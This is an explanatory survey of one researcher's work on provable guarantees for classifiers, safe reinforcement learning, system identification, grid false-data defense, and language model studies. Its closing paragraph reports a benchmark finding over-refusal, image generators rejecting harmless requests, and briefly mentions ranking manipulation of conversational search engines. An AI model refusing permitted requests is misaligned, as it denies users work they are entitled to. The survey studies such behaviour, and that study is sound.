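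No one appears to have published a solution. *Principled Weight Initialisation for Input-Convex Neural Networks* (2023) reports better starting weights for convex networks, and networks using them beat other convex variants on the full ten-class CIFAR-10. These weights may help, since ordinary starting weights are designed for networks that allow negative values, but they don't solve the problem. A solution would also be little evidence of accuracy on new pictures, because a network can fit its training data perfectly and still generalize badly.

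### Mixing an accurate classifier with a robust one

Robust classifiers usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Bai, Zhou and colleagues argue in *MixedNUTS* (2024) that this is why companies rarely deploy them. To address this problem, Bai, Anderson, Kim and Sojoudi extended locally biased smoothing beyond two classes in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023), though their method requires extra training.

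Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi studied a simpler version in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (2023). It takes the probabilities that an accurate classifier and a robust one give to each class, and averages them with weights $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. Suppose the robust classifier puts its chosen class ahead of every rival by at least $m$, for every change in the threat model. In the mixture this lead is worth at least $\alpha m$. Even if the changed input fools the accurate classifier completely, that classifier adds at most $1-\alpha$ to a rival's lead. The mixture therefore keeps its answer if

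$$m \ge \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$, the robust classifier needs a lead of about 0.67. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it would need to be completely certain, and with any smaller $\alpha$, no lead is enough.

The mixture inherits a certificate only if the lead $m$ is proven over the whole threat model, which is harder than proving that the robust classifier keeps its answer. Smoothing can provide such a proof, but for a smaller radius. In the earlier example with averages of 0.9 and 0.1, the smoothed classifier keeps its answer up to a radius of 0.64, but keeps a lead of 0.67 only up to about 0.16. Wherever this certificate applies, the mixture gives the robust classifier's answer, so any gain in accuracy has to come from inputs without this certificate.

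MixedNUTS improves the mixture without retraining either network. Robust classifiers tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. The method exaggerates this difference with a formula that has three adjustable numbers, so that the accurate classifier can override the robust one when the robust one's confidence is low, but not when it is high. Once the attacks have been run on a sample of images, a laptop can choose the three numbers and the mixing weight within ten seconds.

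On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, Bai and colleagues compared MixedNUTS with the best single robust model. Accuracy on clean images rose by 7.86 percentage points and accuracy under attack fell by 0.87 points. This is a good trade, but they measured accuracy under attack with AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, which they strengthened to target the mixture. The result is therefore only an upper limit on the mixture's true robustness, not a certified figure. The condition on $m$ still holds for MixedNUTS, but they estimated the lead by attacking the robust network instead of proving it.

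The same caution applies to RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Compared with the models listed in 2024, MixedNUTS ranked second in robustness on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and third on CIFAR-10, and it was more accurate on clean images than any single robust model. Newer models may have overtaken it. These ranks are not comparable with results from the verification competition, where tools earn points for proofs and valid counterexamples.

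### Guarantees about training

Another kind of guarantee is that training finds the best weights. Adversarial training, the usual way to make a network robust, adjusts the weights to minimize the loss under the worst allowed change to each training example. This problem is nonconvex, and training can be unstable or stop at a poor solution.

Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi made adversarial training a convex problem for networks with one hidden layer in *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022). They extended an existing convex method for ordinary training. On a fixed set of training examples, a ReLU can switch on and off in only finitely many patterns, and within each pattern its output is linear in its weights. Giving each pattern its own weights makes the training problem convex. In adversarial training, the worst change to an input has an effect equal to its size times a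 dual norm, so a formula can replace the inner maximum. Earlier researchers had used LP and SDP relaxations to bound this maximum, but their training problems remained nonconvex.

A solver can find the best solution of the convex problem, but the number of patterns grows very quickly with the dimension of the data. Even a well-trained network has no certificate on new inputs until someone computes one. *Adversarial Training of Two-Layer Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* (2024) extends the approach to units that compute a polynomial, and reports that retraining just the last two layers of deep image classifiers this way made the classifiers much more robust. The guarantee then covers those two layers, with the earlier ones fixed.

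Sojoudi has also studied when a nonconvex problem has no spurious local minima, the false optima where an algorithm that only moves downhill can get stuck. Her main example is matrix sensing, the task of recovering an unknown matrix from a limited number of measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. She and her co-authors examined it in *How Much Restricted Isometry is Needed In Nonconvex Matrix Recovery?* (2018). In the simplest case, the matrix has the rank-one form $zz^\top$, and recovering it is a nonconvex search for a list of numbers $x$ whose product $xx^\top$ fits the measurements.

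The answer depends on how faithfully the measurements preserve size. Let $\mathcal{A}(M)$ be the list of measurements of a matrix $M$. The restricted isometry property requires that, for every low-rank $M$,

$$(1-\delta)\lVert M\rVert^2 \le \lVert \mathcal{A}(M)\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert M\rVert^2$$

A small $\delta$ means little distortion. Researchers already knew that there are no spurious local minima when $\delta$ is small enough, and that they can appear when it is too large. In *Sharp Restricted Isometry Bounds for the Inexistence of Spurious Local Minima*, Zhang and Sojoudi (2019) found the exact threshold for rank one. If $\delta$ is below 1/2, the search can start anywhere and recover the true matrix. At 1/2 or above, recovery is no longer guaranteed, though particular problems may still be easy.

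A good starting point can make up for worse measurements. Zhang and Sojoudi proved that recovery succeeds if the starting error is at most $(1-\delta)^2$ times the error at $x = 0$ and the algorithm moves downhill without stopping at a saddle point, where some direction still leads down. With $\delta = 0.8$, for example, the starting error has to be at most 4% of the error at zero.

Neither result extends to deep networks in general. The convex training problem depends on the hidden layer's inputs, the training data, staying fixed. In a deeper network, the inputs to the second hidden layer change whenever training adjusts the first, so the patterns and the weights no longer separate in the same way. The matrix result requires measurements that are linear in the unknown matrix and distort it only mildly. A deep network multiplies several layers of unknown weights, with ReLUs between them,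 so its outputs are not linear measurements of one low-rank matrix, and the threshold of 1/2 does not apply.

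## How far do her guarantees reach in learned control and large AI models?

Unlike a classifier, a controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes the situation it faces next. A proof about a controller therefore needs a description of how the system responds. Sojoudi's main results on learned control assume a linear response, meaning that the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the control inputs, sometimes with random noise added.

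### A safety guide for a learning controller

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose them, to earn more reward. On a real machine, some of those trials could cause a crash. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control* (Pfrommer, Gautam and colleagues, 2021) pairs the learner with a guide that corrects risky actions. The guide uses model predictive control (MPC), which plans a few steps ahead with a model, applies the first step, then plans again.

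The system follows the equation

$$s_{t+1} = A s_t + B a_t$$

where $s_t$ is the state, $a_t$ is the action, and the designer knows both matrices. A state is safe if it meets a list of linear limits, such as a minimum height and a maximum tilt. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The policy proposes a normal distribution over actions. The randomness lets the learner explore.
2. The guide looks for the closest distribution that satisfies a chance constraint: at every planned step, the probability of an unsafe state must be below $\varepsilon$. The last planned state must also be in a smaller set, again with probability above $1-\varepsilon$, from which some sequence of actions keeps the system safe forever. Without this condition, a plan could end with an aircraft still above the ground but falling too fast to stop.
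3. The system carries out an action drawn from the guide's distribution, which is the same as the learner's if that was already safe enough.
4. The learner adjusts its policy to increase the reward minus a penalty for the size of the correction.

The only randomness is in the learner's own first action, so the model leaves out wind and other disturbances. Because the system is linear, a normal distribution over actions leads to a normal distribution over later states. For a single limit $v$ on a quantity with planned mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance constraint becomes

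$$\mu + \Phi^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma \le v$$

Suppose the limit is 1, the standard deviation is 0.2 and the allowed risk is 5%. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.95)$ is about 1.645, the planned mean must stay below about 0.67. Cutting the risk to 1% lowers that bound to 0.53. With several limits, the guide divides the allowed risk equally among them, which is cautious because the chance of breaking at least one limit is never more than the sum of the separate chances. The constraints are convex, so a standard solver can find the best correction. Estimating the risk from random samples, as Anderson and Sojoudi did for noisy inputs, would take far too many samples here when $\varepsilon$ is small and would make the problem nonconvex.

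Pfrommer and colleagues prove one result about training and one about the finished policy. During training, the expected number of unsafe states over $T$ steps is at most $\varepsilon T$. This can still allow many unsafe states in a long run. With a risk of 1%, the bound allows an expected 10,000 over a million steps. A designer can lower $\varepsilon$ or shrink the safe set to leave a buffer, but the learner then explores less freely.

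The second result is that a policy that maximizes the penalized reward needs no correction from the guide, except possibly in states that the system visits with probability zero. The proof is by contradiction. If the guide still corrected the policy's actions, another policy could propose the corrected actions itself and earn the same reward without the penalty, so the first policy would not be optimal. The designer can therefore remove the guide after training, which saves a lot of computation. Earlier safety filters also corrected a learner's actions, but they gave it little incentive to stop proposing unsafe ones and had to keep running after training.

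The second proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that the policy network can approximate any policy as closely as needed, and that training finds the true maximum. The last assumption is the hardest to meet, because gradient ascent on a neural network isn't guaranteed to find that maximum. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that the designer can still compute the penalty in any region of states to see where the guide would intervene. Even a perfectly trained policy is safe only in the sense that it meets the chance constraint.

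They tested the method on a simulated four-rotor drone that moves in two dimensions. The reward encouraged it to hover close to the ground, and an episode ended early if it hit the ground or tilted more than 0.5 radians. The guide planned 15 steps ahead with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and slightly tightened limits. No safety violations occurred in a million training steps, and the policy performed as well as one trained without the guide. With the guide removed, the policy still reached the maximum episode length of 250 steps. These results are good, but the conditions were easy because the simulator used the same linear equations as the guide. The test therefore doesn't show how well the method works when the model is wrong. The results also come from the best five of ten training runs.

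### Safe reinforcement learning in 2026

Newer methods offer guarantees for nonlinear systems. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the designer knows the dynamics and that there is no noise. They train a backup policy to steer the system into a small region where a simple controller provably keeps it safe. Before each action of the main policy, their method simulates the backup policy from the current state and adjusts the action so that the backup policy can still reach that region. They don't need to certify the backup policy in advance, because the simulation shows whether it works. The method was 100% safe on two simulated tasks, one of them a quadrotor with ten state variables flying a loop. The adjustment is part of the finished policy, so it has to run at every step even after training.

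Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume much less, since their method is given neither the dynamics nor the set of safe states. It learns a probabilistic model of the dynamics and a barrier function, which is meant to be negative in unsafe states. Its MPC planner then discards plans on which the barrier falls too fast. They prove a bound on the probability of leaving the safe set within a given number of steps. For example, suppose the barrier starts close to its maximum of 1, its expected value never falls, and normally distributed disturbances move it by about 0.1 per step. Over ten steps, the bound is about 8%, compared with 33% from the earlier theorem they build on. But the bound requires the real system to meet the limit on how fast the barrier falls, and the planner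 can check that limit only on the learned model.

The linear setting is narrow by these standards, but it gives Pfrommer and colleagues an explicit formula for each limit and a policy that can eventually run without its guide. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) cites their paper. Sojoudi's recent work on reinforcement learning includes *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026), but judging by the titles on ML Anthology's list, her group has not extended the guide to nonlinear or unknown dynamics.

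### Learning the system from data

The guide needs the matrices $A$ and $B$, and for a large system such as a power grid nobody may know them. Fattahi, Matni and Sojoudi (2019), in *Learning Sparse Dynamical Systems from a Single Sample Trajectory*, estimate them from one continuous recording, since engineers can't keep resetting a grid to collect fresh runs. They choose the matrices that minimize

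$$\frac{1}{2T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\lVert x(t+1)-Ax(t)-Bu(t)\rVert^2+\lambda\left(\lVert A\rVert_1+\lVert B\rVert_1\right)$$

Here $x(t)$ is the state, $u(t)$ is the control input and $T$ is the length of the recording. The first term measures how badly the matrices predict the next state. The second adds up the absolute values of their entries, which pushes most entries to exactly zero. This suits a system where each part interacts with only a few others.

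Let $n$ be the number of state variables, $m$ the number of inputs, and $k$ the largest number of variables that directly affect any one state variable. Fattahi and colleagues prove that a recording with a length of order

$$k^2\log(n+m)$$

is enough to find, with high probability, exactly which entries are nonzero and to estimate their values closely. Ordinary least squares, which doesn't use the sparsity, needs an amount of data proportional to $n+m$. If a system grows from a thousand variables to a million and $k$ stays the same, least squares needs a thousand times as much data and the new method at most about twice as much.

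The proof requires a system that is stable or already has a stabilizing controller. The operator must also add random noise to the inputs. If the input always equals the state, for instance, the data depend only on $A+B$, so nobody can tell $A$ and $B$ apart. The variables that affect a given state must also not be too strongly correlated with those that don't. This condition failed in only about 5% of 2,000 randomly generated power systems.

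The simulations are less impressive than their low error rates suggest. For a network of 800 generators, the method had to identify which of 3.84 million matrix entries were zero, and it was wrong on at most 0.1% of them after a recording of only about 384 steps. But the generators formed a tree, so only about 5,600 entries were nonzero, and guessing that every entry was zero would have been wrong on just 0.15% of all entries. The result for 100 generators is more convincing, because the same error rate means at most 60 wrong entries, compared with about 700 nonzero ones. Reaching that rate took about 1,150 steps.

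The same three researchers use such estimates to design controllers in *Efficient Learning of Distributed Linear-Quadratic Controllers* (2019). A distributed controller consists of many local ones, each of which sees only nearby measurements. Finding the best one directly is NP-hard in general. They instead optimize the way the whole system responds to a disturbance, which makes the problem convex, and recover the controller from that response. They also allow for the error in the estimated matrices. They prove that with a recording of order $k^6\log(n+m)$, the controller stabilizes the true system with high probability. Its cost exceeds that of the ideal distributed controller by a fraction of order

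$$k^3\sqrt{\frac{\log(n+m)}{T}} + k\rho^L$$

The first term comes from estimation error and shrinks with more data. The second comes from cutting the response off after $L$ steps and shrinks exponentially as $L$ grows, because $\rho$ is less than 1. Here $k$ also counts connections within the controller.

With $k=5$ and all constants ignored, $k^6\log(n+m)$ is smaller than $n+m$ only for systems with more than about 190,000 variables. The result therefore improves on earlier bounds only for very large or very sparse systems, though the true data requirement may be lower than the bound. Stability is also a weaker property than the one the MPC guide enforces. Disturbances in a stable system die out instead of growing, but the system can still cross a safety limit before they do.

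### Imitation without accidental correlations

A learner can avoid dangerous trials by copying an expert, but it may learn to respond to the wrong cue. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that learns to drive from video that shows the dashboard's brake light. The light is on whenever the expert brakes, so the program learns to brake when the light is on and ignores pedestrians. It drives badly even though it predicts the expert's actions well on the recordings.

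Their method first compresses each image into a short list of features, ideally one for each thing that can vary. It then collects demonstrations from randomly chosen starting states. The method keeps a feature if some part of the starting state is statistically related both to that feature and to one of the expert's next few actions, and otherwise hides it from the learner. The test uses only the starting state because, in later states, almost everything is correlated through a shared past. Choosing the starting state at random removes that correlation.

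Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, as the number of demonstrations goes to infinity, the method never hides a feature that influences the expert. It may still leave some misleading features in place. They also prove that choosing the starting states at random never makes the method worse at removing misleading features and makes it strictly better in some systems. The proofs assume that cause-and-effect relationships stay the same over time, that the expert responds only to information about the true state, and that any response comes within a fixed number of steps.

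In two simulations, balancing a pole on a cart and moving a two-jointed arm, a marker added to the image showed the expert's previous action. Learners with the automatic mask did much better than ordinary imitation. On the cart, they did nearly as well as learners for which a person had covered the marker. A gap remained on the arm, probably because the compression had not separated the features cleanly. Relying on clean separation is the method's main practical weakness, since real camera images are much harder to separate into features. The theorem also concerns only which features the learner sees, so it doesn't guarantee that the resulting policy is safe.

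### False data in the power grid

Misleading data can also come from an attacker. Every few minutes, grid operators estimate the voltages throughout the network from many measurements, and a failure of this step contributed to the 2003 blackout in North America. The standard method solves a nonconvex problem and can return a wrong answer even when the data are perfect. In *Boundary Defense against Cyber Threat for Power System Operation* (2019), Jin, Lavaei, Sojoudi and Baldick use an idea similar to one in her early work on power grids. They describe the grid by squared voltages and by products of the voltages at the two ends of each line. The measurements are linear in these quantities, so solving a convex problem can both estimate the voltages and identify the false data.

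If an attacker falsifies all the data in one area of the grid, nobody can recover the true state there, so Jin and colleagues aim to stop the error from spreading. They give each line a vulnerability index in each direction, which measures how heavily the estimate must rely on the trustworthy measurements near the line to balance the worst possible pattern of false ones. They prove that if the outward index is below 1 for every line on the area's boundary, every measurement the method flags is false, and the method recovers the true state of the rest of the grid once the operator removes the attacked area.

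On a synthetic version of the US grid with plentiful measurements, 59% of lines on average had an index below 1 in both directions. A single weak line on an area's boundary voids the guarantee, so this figure is not the share of areas protected. But an operator can compute the index before any attack and see which lines need more sensors. Unusually, the guarantee holds however false the data are, as long as the false data are confined to the locations it allows.

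### Large language and image models

Each of these proofs relies on equations for the system or on assumptions about its causes and effects. Few such equations or assumptions are available for large AI models, and Sojoudi's recent papers about them mostly report measurements. She has three such papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference.

*Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is the most theoretical of these papers. Language models that learn a new fact can draw correct conclusions from it, but they also start to make things up. Huang and colleagues argue that both behaviors come from out-of-context reasoning, in which a model combines separate pieces of its training data. If a model learns that several people live in Paris and speak French, and then that Raul lives in Paris, it concludes that Raul speaks French. If it learns instead that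 those people code in Java, it concludes, without basis, that Raul does too.

They measured this in five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models learned a fact about every person in a fictitious list, but the matching conclusion for only 20% of them. For the other people, the researchers ranked ten possible answers by the probability the model gave each, with the most probable at rank 0. The expected conclusion had an average rank between 0.00 and 0.13 for real links between cities and languages. For invented links, its average rank was 2.10 or lower in 18 of 20 cases, so the models usually favored the unjustified conclusion. Both exceptions were from Qwen-2-7B. Its average rank for cities paired with the wrong languages was 4.55, about what random guessing would give, which suggests that facts a model learned earlier can block a false association.

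The proof concerns a far simpler model, with one layer and only an attention mechanism, the component that combines information from different words. A small table shows the idea:

| | Lives in Paris | Speaks French |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | ? |

Filling the gap by minimizing the nuclear norm, the sum of the table's singular values, gives 1 because it favors tables with a simple shared pattern. Minimizing the sum of the squared entries gives 0. Huang and colleagues prove that gradient descent favors a small nuclear norm when the model stores two of its matrices separately, and they found that a version that stores only their product could not draw the conclusion at all. The calculation is the same if the second column is "codes in Java", so the same mathematics produces both sound inferences and hallucinations. The theorem explains the simple model. The same mechanism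 plausibly operates in large models, and the measurements support this but don't prove it.

Two other papers test claims about what happens inside language models. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature has one clear meaning, and they often have another language model write an explanation of it, but these explanations tend to be too broad. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) look for sentences that closely resemble those that activate a feature but do not activate it. For example, if an explanation says that a feature represents animals, a sentence about cats that does not activate the feature is evidence against the explanation.

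Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, apply similar tests to features that supposedly represent reasoning. Their theoretical analysis, which they call stylized, shows how favoring few active features can preserve simple cues that accompany reasoning and discard its more varied content. To check for this, they insert such cues into other text and use a language model to search for counterexamples. The paper appeared at ICML 2026, another leading conference, as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives independent reason for doubt, reporting that simple random baselines can compete with fully trained autoencoders on four standard measures. Tests of this kind can refute an explanation, but they cannot prove that it holds for untested inputs.

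Sojoudi also co-authored a 2024 study of ranking manipulation in conversational search engines. Her third NeurIPS paper, *OVERT* (2025), written with Cheng, Huang and others, introduces a benchmark for over-refusal, the tendency of image generators to reject harmless requests. The researchers automatically generated harmless test prompts, along with a set of harmful ones. They found over-refusal in several leading models and across many kinds of request. Models that handled harmful prompts more safely tended to refuse more harmless ones.
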